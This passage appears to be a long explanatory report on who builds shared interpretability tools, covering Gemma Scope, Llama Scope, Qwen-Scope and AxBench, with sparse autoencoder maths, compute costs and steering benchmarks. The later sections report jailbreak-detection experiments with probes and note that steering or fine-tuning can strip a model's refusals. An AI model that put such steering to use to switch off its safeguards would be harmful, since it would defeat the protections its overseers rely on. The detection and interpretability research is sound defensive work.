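# Who builds the shared tools of alignment research: frontier labs, universities and public funders

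## What the shared materials are, and who is able to make them

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and how to find out when they do not. One branch, interpretability, examines what a model's internals represent and how they produce its outputs. The internals are the model's parameters and its activations (the numbers it computes between input and output).

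Little of this work starts from nothing. Someone who wants to know how a language model represents a false statement needs a model to look inside, a collection of true and false sentences, and software to record what happens, and usually gets all of them from somebody else. An artifact is a reusable research product of this sort, one that others can download or query. The makers include frontier labs (companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which train the most capable models), universities, public bodies, and independent builders, meaning nonprofits, small groups and individuals outside both labs and universities. They make six main kinds of artifact:

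- Weights and checkpoints. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone can download the final weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama, though the maker may keep the training data and code secret. A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters from one point during training. Pythia, a family of small models, comes with many of them, so researchers can watch an ability appear. A fully open model comes with weights, checkpoints, data and code.
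- Datasets. A typical one in alignment is a table of questions, each with two chatbot answers and a note of which answer a person preferred.
- Dictionaries. A dictionary is a long list of directions in a model's activations, many of which seem to match a concept. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope is a large collection of them.
- Viewers. These are websites or programs for inspecting a model's insides. On Neuronpedia, a visitor can look up one entry of a dictionary and read the texts that set it off.
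- Code libraries. One is circuit-tracer, software that Michael Hanna and three colleagues published in 2025 for following a computation through a model.
- Hosted inference. Here somebody else runs the model and takes requests over the internet. Companies usually sell black-box access, which lets customers send inputs and read outputs; the National Deep Inference Fabric, a university service, also lets researchers reach the internals.

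### How a dictionary works

When a language model reads a word, each of its layers produces an activation, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. A single number from the list rarely means much. Many interpretability researchers suspect that the activation as a whole is a sum of a few meaningful directions out of a very large set, and that a small network can learn the set. That network is a sparse autoencoder, or SAE. In the form that Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, describe, an encoder turns the activation x into a list of coefficients f(x), most of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

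f(x) = σ(V·x + c)

rebuilt x = W·f(x) + b

The function σ sets small entries to zero. The columns of W are the directions, which together make up the dictionary, and each entry is a latent. There are many more latents than numbers in x. Training adjusts V, c, W and b to keep both the squared error between x and its rebuilt version and a penalty λ for every nonzero coefficient low.

Suppose each activation has two numbers and the dictionary has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), with b = (0.5, 0.5). For some sentence, the model produces x = (3.5, 4.5). The encoder subtracts b to get (3, 4), then takes the dot product with each direction, which gives 3, 4, and 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. If σ zeroes everything below 4.5, then f(x) = (0, 0, 5). The decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) + (0.5, 0.5) = (3.5, 4.5), which is exactly x. The coefficients (3, 4, 0) would also reconstruct x exactly,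 but they use two latents, so the penalty would be 2λ instead of λ.

The arithmetic doesn't show what the third direction means, so somebody has to gather the texts on which its coefficient is largest. If they are all recipes, "recipes" becomes the working label. Real dictionaries also rebuild activations imperfectly, and Lieberum and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not agreed on a reliable measure of dictionary quality.

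*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, 2024) describes transcoders, which have much the same form but a different target. A transcoder takes the input to one component of a model and predicts that component's output, so that a researcher can trace a computation through the component.

### Expensive to make, nearly free to copy

Most of these artifacts are expensive to make but cost almost nothing to share. Google DeepMind used more than a fifth as much computation on Gemma Scope as was used to train GPT-3. Each additional download of the finished files costs almost nothing and leaves other users no worse off. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), a study of how AI agents store information, used transcoders with 163,840 latents each that Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen had already trained and released, which avoided the expense of training them again.

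Economists call a good nonrival if one person's use does not interfere with another's, and a public good if it is also impossible to exclude people who don't pay. A file on the open web under a permissive licence meets both conditions. Public goods are usually underproduced because each user would rather someone else paid, and the maker bears the whole fixed cost while most of the benefit goes to people who don't have to pay.

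Open-source software gives some idea of the sums. Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou of Harvard Business School, quoted in Willison (2025), estimate that the widely used open-source programs cost $4.15 billion to write and are worth $8.8 trillion to users. The larger figure is what companies would spend if each had to develop every program for itself (heise online, *Harvard study*). That surely overstates what they would pay, since companies without free software would pool their money or buy from a vendor. But even if the estimate were a hundred times too high, the benefit would still be about twenty times the cost. About 3,000 developers account for 95 percent of the value.

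Hosted inference and, to a lesser degree, viewers fit the pattern less well. Each request uses machine time that another user could have had, and the operator can require a password or a fee. Someone has to keep paying for such a service as long as people use it, whereas a dictionary on a file server needs one large payment at the start.

A single party will make a public good if its own gains cover the cost, and this probably explains much of what companies give away. Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, list some of the gains: outsiders test and debug the release, new employees arrive already knowing the company's tools, and the company can sell products that go with them. A release can also lead more researchers to work on the company's own models. Google published BERT, a language model, in 2018, and by 2021 around 3% of all papers at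 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, studied or used models in the BERT family.

University researchers have less to gain from building tools, because they are rewarded mainly for publishing papers. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) sorted about 6,000 papers on large general-purpose models from eight conferences. Nearly half proposed algorithms, while 1.5% were about toolkits and infrastructure.

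### Which inputs each party holds

A party willing to pay for shared materials may still lack the means to make them, and the best-documented gap is in computing power. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly statistical survey, lists 95 notable AI models from 2025. Companies made 87 of them and universities made one; the rest came from joint teams and other bodies. Epoch AI, the research group that compiled the count, picks models by hand for technical advances, historical importance or citations, so the count covers prominent models, not research in general.

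Spending is just as lopsided. Google reported more than $150 billion of capital expenditure in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that among American computing departments that train PhD students, annual research spending was $45.5 million even at the 90th percentile. Google's total is more than 3,000 times as large, though the comparison is loose because that total includes data centres that serve its customers. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation, the field's main public funder in the United States, awarded $35 million for a centre to run a permanent national AI resource.

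Besiroglu and colleagues studied the quarter of 650 notable models that used the most computation for their time. The share produced by academic labs fell from about 65% in the early 2010s to about 10% in the early 2020s. In December 2024, Klyman, Bao and colleagues wrote in *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* that companies had over a thousand times more computing power than universities. In the same week earlier that year, Princeton announced that it would buy 300 H100s, then the best AI chips, and Meta announced plans for 350,000.

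The best figures on the computing power available to individual researchers come from *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions in April 2024. A typical respondent could use four GPUs, the processors on which AI models run, for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for renting more. The sample is small and was recruited by word of mouth and social media, though Allen and Taufer still relied on it in November 2026. Khandelwal and colleagues also measured how long training takes on such hardware. Pythia's one-billion-parameter model originally took three days to train on 64 GPUs; with careful settings, four A100 GPUs could train it in 18 days. The 6.9-billion-parameter version would take 170 days on the same four GPUs.

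Some studies do not find computing power to be the bottleneck. Hao and colleagues found a median of four GPUs per accepted paper and no strong difference in GPU numbers between universities and companies, although only about one paper in six stated a number. *Resource Democratization* surveyed more than 500 AI researchers and found that they worried more about talent and data than about computing. These findings are compatible with a shortage of computing power because most papers use a model that already exists. Hao and colleagues did find significantly higher GPU counts in papers about pre-training, the initial and most expensive stage of building a model. The shortage therefore affects people who want to make an artifact much more than those who use one. Respondents may also have chosen projects to suit the machines they had, which would hide some of the problem.

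Companies have other things that money alone can't buy. Only the owner of a closed model can train a dictionary on its activations or publish its checkpoints. Stanford HAI reports that in 2025 developers released 80 of the 95 notable models without their training code, and that the most common form of release was an API, which lets users send requests to a model that stays on the company's machines. Companies that run popular assistants also see millions of real conversations, whereas a university would have to recruit volunteers to produce similar ones.

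Making these materials also takes engineers. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that large clusters break down often and need dedicated staff, while PhD research is mostly the work of individuals or small teams. Klyman and colleagues put average pay at $113,000 for an American computer science professor and $335,000 for an AI research scientist at a company like Meta. Of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada in 2024, 62.75% went to industry and 31.59% to academia, but Stanford HAI attributes all of the growth in their number since 2022 to academia.

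Universities offer independence and time, but both are limited. Klyman and colleagues argue that academics can act as neutral arbiters and can follow a question for years without a product deadline. But 29.3% of the papers whose funding Hao and colleagues could identify had corporate money. Allen and Taufer describe professors who spend their time on proposals, budgets and compliance. The National Science Foundation funded 19% of applications in fiscal 2025, down from 26% a year earlier, so more of that effort now goes into proposals that fail. Even a university that can wait ten years for a result can lack staff for urgent maintenance, such as fixing a broken website.

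### Why the old division of labour does not settle the matter

This imbalance would do little harm if science worked as it is often described, with universities doing the basic research, which is hard to sell, and companies turning it into products. Drug development still works roughly this way. Neil Thompson of MIT explains in an interview with Eastwood in *Study* that academics can look for new drug targets at a reasonable cost while companies pay for the clinical trials.

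Thompson, Nur Ahmed and Muntasir Wahed argue that AI does not divide in the same place. One reason, which Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI* sets out, is that basic and applied work overlap. Researchers at Google Brain devised the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, in 2017. It was a basic advance, and companies were using it in their models almost at once. The other reason is that a large model does not come in parts. "You can't break it apart in an easy way," Thompson told Eastwood: whoever wants to add something to ChatGPT has to build on the entire existing model, which a company owns and a university could not afford to reproduce. Thompson draws a consequence for oversight as well. One way to audit a company's model for fairness is to build another model to compare it with, and that takes the very resources universities lack. (Microsoft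 and IBM are among the funders of Thompson's group at MIT, which has not softened the argument.)

The argument is convincing for whole models but weaker for the smaller artifacts around them, because the work on some of these can be divided. Liang (2024) concludes in *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* that academia and industry each contribute something nearly irreplaceable, and transcoders are an example. Dunefsky, then at Yale, tested them on models of 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters, a scale within reach of a university. Google DeepMind's team soon trained a set for a model of over two billion parameters and released it for free with the rest of Gemma Scope. Both steps required access to the model's weights, so nobody outside the company could have taken either with a closed model.

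## Gemma Scope: a company trains dictionaries and gives them away

Google DeepMind has trained and published two large collections of dictionaries for anyone to use. Gemma Scope came out on 31 July 2024 and covers Gemma 2, a family of open-weight models. Gemma Scope 2 followed on 19 December 2025 and covers the newer Gemma 3. Between the two releases, the team behind both decided that SAEs should no longer be a research priority.

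### From text to a published dictionary

Each SAE is trained on one site in one model, so a full suite needs many SAEs. A language model is a stack of layers, and Gemma 2 9B, the version with nine billion parameters, has 42. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between words, and an MLP block, which processes each word by itself. Both add their output to a running total called the residual stream. Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs on the output of each block and on the residual stream at the end of each layer, which gives 42 × 3 = 126 sites for Gemma 2 9B.

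The Gemma Scope team ran Gemma 2 over billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) of the same kind of text Google had used to train the original Gemma. At each site they recorded the activation for every token, shuffled the activations in groups of about a million and wrote them to disk. Training jobs then read the activations back in batches of 4,096 and adjusted each SAE to rebuild them. Most SAEs were trained on 4 or 8 billion tokens, and the widest, with about a million latents each, on 16 billion.

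To test each SAE, the team swapped its rebuilt activations into the model and measured how much this worsened the model's next-token predictions. Predictions worsened least on formulaic mathematics problems and most on Europarl, a multilingual collection of parliamentary proceedings. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that this is because the training text was mostly English. Gemma Scope is therefore less accurate for studying other languages.

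The team put the results on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, along with a tutorial. The main release contains more than 400 SAEs and 30 million latents, although many of the latents probably overlap. The total is over 2,000 SAEs, counting versions with different degrees of sparsity. The licence, CC-BY-4.0, lets anyone use and adapt the files, even commercially, as long as they credit the source. Gemma 2 itself comes under Google's own licence, which gives researchers less freedom.

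### The threshold and the penalty

To set small coefficients to zero, Gemma Scope uses a rule called JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own threshold θ:

JumpReLU(z) = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise

Training sets the threshold θ along with the other parameters. JumpReLU lets the number of active latents vary from token to token, while TopK, a common alternative, keeps the k largest coefficients for every token.

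The squared error and the penalty for active latents together make up the loss:

loss = ‖x − rebuilt x‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

Here ‖f(x)‖₀ is the number of nonzero coefficients. Earlier SAEs penalised the sum of the coefficients instead, which pushes all of them towards zero, including those of latents that should be active. With a count, the penalty for an active latent is the same whether its coefficient is 3 or 300.

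Counting makes the threshold θ hard to train, however. Training adjusts a parameter according to how the loss changes when that parameter moves slightly, but a slight move in θ usually leaves the count unchanged, so the computed slope is zero and θ never moves. Lieberum and colleagues avoided this problem with a straight-through estimator, which replaces the true slope with an approximation based on values in a narrow band around the threshold. The SAE rebuilds activations poorly if the band is too wide, and the thresholds fail to train if it is too narrow.

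It is also hard to know in advance how many active latents a given λ will produce. For the later suite, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, chose a target number L* and penalised departures from it:

loss = ‖x − rebuilt x‖² + λ(2/L*)(‖f(x)‖₀ − L*)²

If L* is 50, an activation with 50 active latents incurs no penalty, while one with 40 or 60 incurs λ × (2/50) × 10² = 4λ. They also penalized latents that are active very often, since these tend to be harder to interpret. In its strongest form, this penalty eliminated every latent that was active on more than 10% of tokens.

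### Seventeen pebibytes of activations

The formulas are simple enough for a student to program in an afternoon. The obstacle is the volume of data. Each activation in Gemma 2 9B is a list of 3,584 numbers, and the team stored each number in 4 bytes:

3,584 × 4 bytes = 14,336 bytes per token

14,336 bytes × 8 billion tokens ≈ 115 trillion bytes, or about 100 tebibytes (TiB), per site

100 TiB × 126 sites = 12,600 TiB, or about 12 pebibytes (PiB)

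The smaller Gemma 2 2B brought the total to about 17 PiB. Longer training runs, some work on the 27-billion-parameter model and spare tokens raised it to around 20 PiB, enough to fill more than 1,000 20-terabyte hard drives.

The drives also have to be fast. Lieberum and colleagues report that one training step for an SAE with 131,000 latents took 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips. Each step uses 4,096 activations, or about 59 megabytes, so the drives must deliver more than a gigabyte per second for a single SAE. At that speed, training on 8 billion tokens takes about a day. Many of the 2,000 SAEs were smaller, but even at half a day each, training them one after another would take nearly three years. The hardware that academics typically reported in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey would not be nearly enough. Google DeepMind (2024) estimated that the whole effort used about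 15% as much computation as training Gemma 2 9B.

The team stored the activations because it wanted to train several SAEs at each site with different values of λ, and rerunning the model is expensive. It calculated that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days usually cost less than a tenth as much as generating them again. Lieberum and colleagues add that this advantage disappears if disk space is short or if researchers know in advance exactly which settings they want.

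### How Fudan University avoided the disks

Within a few months, a group at Fudan University in Shanghai and two partner institutes had built a suite without storing activations on disk. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) describes 256 SAEs and transcoders for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, covering 32 layers, four sites per layer and two dictionary sizes. The activations took up about 8,000 bytes per token and the text took up 2, so the group stored only the text. A copy of Llama on each GPU fills a buffer in memory with activations, and the SAE trains on random draws from the buffer. When the SAE has used half the buffer, Llama refills it and the program shuffles the contents.

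With this method, one A100 GPU is enough to train an SAE on a model of eight billion parameters. But the method discards each activation after using it to train the smaller dictionary at a site, so Llama has to compute it again for the larger one. This is tolerable with two dictionaries per site, but it would have been much less so for Gemma Scope, where the team wanted many versions and kept changing the settings.

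Llama Scope is therefore a limited exception to the rule that only companies can build these tools. One A100 can train one SAE, but the suite has 256. The partners included the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a large state-backed institute, so the project probably had more resources than an ordinary professor's group. It also depended on Meta's release of Llama's weights and on a version of the SAE that OpenAI researchers had developed.

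The university suite is better for science in one respect, because other groups can repeat and check the work. He and colleagues trained on SlimPajama, a public collection of text, and published their code. Nobody outside Google can repeat the training of Gemma Scope, because its text is private. When He and colleagues inspected a sample of latents by hand, they could find no meaning for about 10% of them. They also found that dictionaries trained on the base model worked about as well on the chat version of Llama, which saves training a separate set.

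### Dictionaries that span several layers

Google DeepMind announced the second suite in *Gemma Scope 2* (2025). The company reports storing about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as for the first suite, and training over one trillion parameters in total. Gemma Scope 2 has SAEs and transcoders for every layer of all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Each has one version for the base model and another for the chat model. The team fine-tuned the chat versions on Gemma's replies to prompts from public chat datasets. The licence is again CC-BY-4.0.

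The bigger technical change is a set of dictionaries that cover more than one layer. A model may spread a concept over several layers or carry it forward from one layer to the next, and separate SAEs then learn a partial or duplicate version at each layer. A cross-layer transcoder is designed to learn the concept once. Each of its latents reads the input to the MLP in one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

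This makes it very large, because a latent needs a separate output direction for every layer it affects. In a model with L layers, latents in the first layer need L directions each, those in the next need L − 1, and so on. If every layer has the same number of latents, the decoder consists of

L + (L − 1) + … + 1 = L(L + 1)/2

blocks of parameters, whereas a set of single-layer transcoders needs only L. Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers, which means 351 blocks instead of 26. With 10,000 latents per layer and 1,152 numbers per direction, the decoder alone would have about 4 billion parameters, four times as many as the model it is supposed to explain. Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers and would need 1,953 blocks.

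McDougall and colleagues reduced the computation by using code that skips the zeros, since only a few latents are active for any token. Computation then grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers instead of its square. The parameters still had to fit in memory, so the team split them across many chips. It also started from finished single-layer dictionaries, which are easier to train in parallel. Joining these together produced many latents for the same concept, so the team went through the layers in order and, for each latent it kept, removed the most similar ones in later layers.

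Even Google applied the full cross-layer transcoder design only to its two smallest models, which have 270 million and one billion parameters. Every model has a crosscoder, a related kind of dictionary, that covers just four of its layers. On a test prompt, the cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 3 1B needed fewer latents than single-layer transcoders to account for the same share of influence on the model's output, which gives researchers a smaller diagram to read.

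### A second suite after a change of mind

In a 2024 progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were scaling SAEs to larger models and doing basic science on them. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, most of whom had worked on Gemma Scope, announced they were giving fundamental SAE research lower priority.

Smith and colleagues had wanted to know if SAEs could do anything practical better than simpler methods. The task was to recognise a harmful purpose in a user's prompt, even when the user disguises it with a jailbreak, wording meant to get around a model's safety training. They compared SAEs with a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, using weights fitted to labelled examples, and needs very little compute to train. They trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other datasets, some with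 jailbreaks that had not appeared in training.

The probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A classifier using a single SAE latent could not fit even the training examples. One using about 20 latents did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on the new ones, and fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap. A probe using the SAE's reconstructed activations also did worse, which suggests that the SAE had lost information the task needed.

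A supervised method has an advantage here because the researcher tells it what to look for. SAEs might be more useful for finding things nobody thought to look for, and in this project they helped the team notice that the harmful and harmless examples had different formatting, such as brackets at the end. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results on such tasks with simpler tools. Smith and colleagues changed course because of a run of negative results from several groups and a shortage of clear successes. They say their own experiment would not have been enough. They speculated that the field had over-invested in SAEs. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, later told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with an interview podcast, that he had become "a big convert to probes".

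Nine months later the team released a suite five times the size. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* acknowledges that the team has deprioritised fundamental research on such tools but still hopes that these will be useful to the community. Supplying the tools is consistent with doing less research on them, because Smith and colleagues had kept SAEs as a tool, particularly for investigating strange behaviour in a model. Much of the training code also already existed. McDougall and colleagues say that good outside research with Gemma Scope encouraged them. The open problems they list are mainly about debugging odd behaviour and tracing computations, and they show little enthusiasm for new kinds of SAE. For chat models, they followed the March recommendation to take a dictionary trained on ordinary text and fine-tune it on some chat data.

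A cynic could say that the company gave away Gemma Scope 2 because it had concluded the dictionaries were worth little. That doesn't explain the original Gemma Scope, which the team released while SAEs were still at the centre of its plans.

Outside users depend heavily on one team's priorities. A dictionary for Gemma 2 does not fit Gemma 3, so somebody has to pay for new dictionaries whenever researchers move to a newer model. Google's documentation keeps the original suite available, but it only helps people willing to study the older models. Smith and colleagues asked whether SAEs of acceptable quality could be made much more cheaply, which would make outsiders less dependent on that team. A third suite would have to compete with other priorities, since Shah and Farquhar (2026) write in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that Google DeepMind's safety team now concentrates more on getting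 its work into production.

### Alibaba's dictionaries as a development tool

In spring 2026 the Qwen team at the Chinese technology company Alibaba released dictionaries for its own open-weight models. *Qwen-Scope* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 groups of SAEs for seven models, with one SAE for every layer. The SAEs cover only the residual stream.

| Suite | Maker | Models | Sites | Most latents in one SAE | Training text |
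|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Google DeepMind | Gemma 2: 2B, 9B, part of 27B | Attention, MLP, residual stream | About 1 million | Private |
| Llama Scope | Fudan University and partners | Llama-3.1-8B | Attention, MLP, residual stream | 128,000 | Public |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Google DeepMind | Gemma 3: 270M to 27B | Attention, MLP, residual stream | About 1 million | Private, plus public chat prompts |
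| Qwen-Scope | Alibaba | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, 1.7B to 35B | Residual stream | 128,000 | Private |

Whereas Google presented its suites as instruments for safety research, Deng and colleagues mainly present theirs as a way to build better models. Their basic operation is steering, which adds a multiple of a latent's direction d to an activation h:

new h = h + αd

A positive α strengthens the concept and a negative α suppresses it. In one example, a Qwen model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. The researchers found a strongly active latent for Chinese text, and when they suppressed it, the reply came out in English.

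They then used the same latents in training. Penalising unwanted activity in the Chinese latents cut the share of replies that slipped into Chinese from 0.81% to 0.22% in a model with 1.7 billion parameters, but only from 0.96% to 0.66% in one with 8 billion. A second experiment dealt with endless repetition, which rarely occurs during reinforcement learning, when a model tries out answers and receives scores. The researchers steered the model into repeating itself in one answer per group, so that it would learn from the bad score. Repetition dropped much faster than in ordinary training. Scores on a multilingual mathematics test rose in all three models, while scores on following instructions fell slightly. An earlier attempt to steer the models towards better answers had failed, because it is easier to induce a fault than a correct chain of reasoning.

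These results don't contradict what Smith and colleagues found. The repetition experiment compares steering with no steering, so it doesn't show whether a direction found by a cheaper method would have worked as well. But the results show why a company might pay for dictionaries even if nobody outside downloads them. If the SAEs help fix Alibaba's own models, the company gets some return on its money before it publishes them.

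### Why companies release some dictionaries and keep others

Lieberum and colleagues say they released Gemma Scope because SAEs had become so expensive that research outside industry was suffering. The free licence and the tutorial are consistent with that. But, as with BERT, the company also benefits when other people study its models in particular. In its 2024 launch post, Google DeepMind said it hoped to make Gemma 2 "the best model family for open mechanistic interpretability research", and Deng and colleagues have similar hopes for Qwen.

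Both Gemma Scope papers also end by listing questions the team would like others to answer. One is what fine-tuning does to a model's internals. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) examines this subject and draws on Gemma Scope 2. Google gets the findings for free and can try the methods on its private models.

Recruitment is a plausible motive, though neither paper mentions it. Google DeepMind's wider safety team was hiring: it reported in August 2024 that it had grown by 39% the year before and by 37% so far that year. According to the announcement of Gemma Scope 2, ARENA, a training programme for people who want to work in alignment, will switch its course material to the new suite, so Google may get some of the ready-trained recruits that Besiroglu and colleagues mention. Reputation may also have been a motive, since the company called Gemma Scope 2 the largest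 open release of interpretability tools by any AI lab. It is hard to say how much each motive counted, and a team that sincerely wants to help outsiders may need the other arguments to get a budget.

There are also reasons to withhold such tools, including the risk of misuse. The operation that suppresses stray Chinese could also suppress a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Deng and colleagues admit that interpretability research still lacks adequate safeguards against misuse. They forbid users to interfere with a model's capabilities except for scientific research, or to generate harmful content, which they define partly by reference to "socialist core values". The project's owner reserves the right to interpret these terms. This makes Qwen-Scope legally riskier to use than Gemma Scope, especially for a company that wants to build on it. The added danger from either suite is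 probably small, because anyone with an open model's weights can already remove its refusals by fine-tuning it.

Trade secrets matter more, and how much they matter depends mostly on the model. Gemma's weights were public before Gemma Scope existed, so the dictionaries revealed little that a competitor couldn't already find out. Dictionaries for a closed model could reveal more. Anthropic has trained dictionaries of up to 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI has trained some of up to 16 million on GPT-4. According to He and colleagues, both models are proprietary, and so is the ratio of latents to values in an activation. Since the number of latents is public, anyone who knew the ratio could work out the size of the activations, a detail of the model's design. Publishing the dictionaries would reveal that size directly. Outsiders would also have little use for the dictionaries,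 because they have no activations to feed into them.

None of the four suites covers a company's closed flagship model. Google DeepMind's dictionaries cover Gemma models up to Gemma 3 27B, but not Gemini, the model it sells. The company said it extended the suite to 27 billion parameters because some behaviours emerge only in larger models, a reason that applies more strongly to Gemini than to any Gemma model.

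## AxBench and other outside tests of the released dictionaries

After Google DeepMind and Fudan University published their dictionaries, anyone could download one and try it on a problem, and many researchers did. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) classified 138 studies of SAEs in language processing, with a cutoff of 12 October 2026. At least 64 of them, or 46%, are labelled as work that uses or compares existing dictionaries and does not mainly aim to build new ones. The total could be higher because the published chart divides these studies into two groups that can overlap, 64 that described latents and 55 that edited a model or built a system. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that these counts do not establish how common a practice is across the field.

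The benefits such studies report can be hard to judge. In one study covered by the survey, researchers strengthened a set of Gemma Scope latents involved in sentiment, and Gemma 2 2B's F1 score on film reviews, a measure of accuracy out of 100, rose from 45 to 82. But with a differently worded prompt, the model scored 86 without the intervention, and strengthening the latents added only 3 points.

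### How AxBench works

In January 2025, less than six months after the release of Gemma Scope, a mostly Stanford group published *AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025), which systematically compared the dictionaries with simpler methods. *AxBench* tested how well each method could detect a concept in a text and steer a model to write about it. The group used the instruction-following versions of Gemma 2 2B (layers 10 and 20) and Gemma 2 9B (layers 20 and 31). For each of these four sites, they drew 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope latents.

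Most of the competing methods need examples. For each concept, AxBench assembled 72 texts that contain it, written by GPT-4o-mini, and 72 that don't, for less than a cent. The texts used to test detection were harder because some used a related word in a different sense.

In the steering test, the model answers an ordinary instruction while a method pushes it towards the concept. If the concept is the Golden Gate Bridge and the instruction is to write a bread recipe, a good answer is a usable recipe that brings in the bridge. Another language model gives the answer 0, 1 or 2 points each for including the concept (c), following the instruction (i) and fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

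score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer with 2, 1 and 2 points scores 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5. If any of the three is 0, the score is 0, so a fluent answer about the bridge that doesn't address the recipe scores 0.

The closest competitor to the SAE was difference-in-means, which takes one subtraction to compute:

w = (average activation on texts with the concept) − (average activation on texts without it)

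To steer the model, the group added a multiple of w to the activation, as Alibaba's researchers did with latents. For the SAE, the group replaced w with the direction of the latent whose label matched the concept. For each method and concept, it tried 14 steering strengths, chose the best on five instructions and reported the score on five others.

AxBench also tested prompting, where a language model writes an instruction to include the concept, and fine-tuning on the example texts. Two forms of fine-tuning, LoRA and LoReFT, train only a small number of extra parameters. ReFT-r1, which the paper introduced, learns a single direction for both detection and steering.

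### What the scores show

The table gives averages over the four sites. AUROC measures detection. It is the probability that a method ranks a text containing the concept above one without it, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | not tested | 0.741 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
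| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen using the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting steered best by a wide margin. Difference-in-means also beat the SAE, but less decisively, winning 58.7% of head-to-head comparisons with ties counted as half. Both methods scored poorly on a scale that goes up to 2. The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than the SAE, so the claim in the paper's subtitle that "even simple baselines" outperform SAEs holds for only some of the baselines.

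The comparison favours the SAE because every concept came from Gemma Scope's own labels, so the dictionary should have had a latent for each. But it also handicaps the SAE, which had only the label, while the competing methods learned from examples. Wu and colleagues therefore also used the examples to choose the best latent. This raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering. The gain in detection suggests that many labels had pointed to an unsuitable latent. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the labels, which a language model had generated, tend to describe particular words and miss abstract ideas, and that this explains at least part of the SAEs' poor performance.

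In a later test on a different model, an SAE again did worse than difference-in-means, though this time prompting did too. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, the benchmark, CLaS-Bench, tested how well various methods make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer in a chosen language. Difference-in-means scored 84.5 out of 100, an English prompt 67.7 and an SAE 42.3. However, SAEs existed for only five of the model's layers, so difference-in-means had more layers to choose from.

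### New labels for Gemma Scope latents

If the labels were at fault, better ones should help. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) relabelled Gemma Scope latents using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions. A latent that is active mainly in posts tagged "baseball" gets the label "baseball". For each forum, they kept up to 50 of the clearest matches and ran AxBench's steering test on Gemma 2 9B.

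On several forums, the relabelled latents scored close to what Wu and colleagues had reported for LoRA, but still below prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen also tested 100 random latents with their Neuronpedia labels and got scores about as low as the original ones. The relabelled latents came from sparser Gemma Scope SAEs than the ones AxBench used, but a further comparison suggested sparsity made little difference. Much of the original failure therefore seems to come from the labels and the choice of latents.

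The two sets of results are not directly comparable. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only latents that closely matched popular tags and used different layers, and prompting also did better on their simpler concepts. They showed that Gemma Scope contains some latents that steer well, but someone with a particular concept in mind may not find one for it. They describe this kind of steering as "controlled damage" to the model, more useful for checking a label than for running a product. Their repair took little compute, since the whole experiment takes less than a day on a single H100 machine for most forums and needs no new dictionary.

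### Ordinary probes on 113 tasks

Kantamneni and colleagues tested detection more thoroughly, with 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline made the front page or a sentence is grammatical. This was only partly an outside test, because two of the five authors, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, had worked on Gemma Scope.

For each task, they ran Gemma 2 9B on the texts and passed its activation at the last token through a Gemma Scope SAE. They kept the 16 or 128 latents that differed most between "yes" and "no" examples and trained a simple classifier on them. They compared this with five standard classifiers trained directly on the activation. They repeated the main experiments with Llama Scope.

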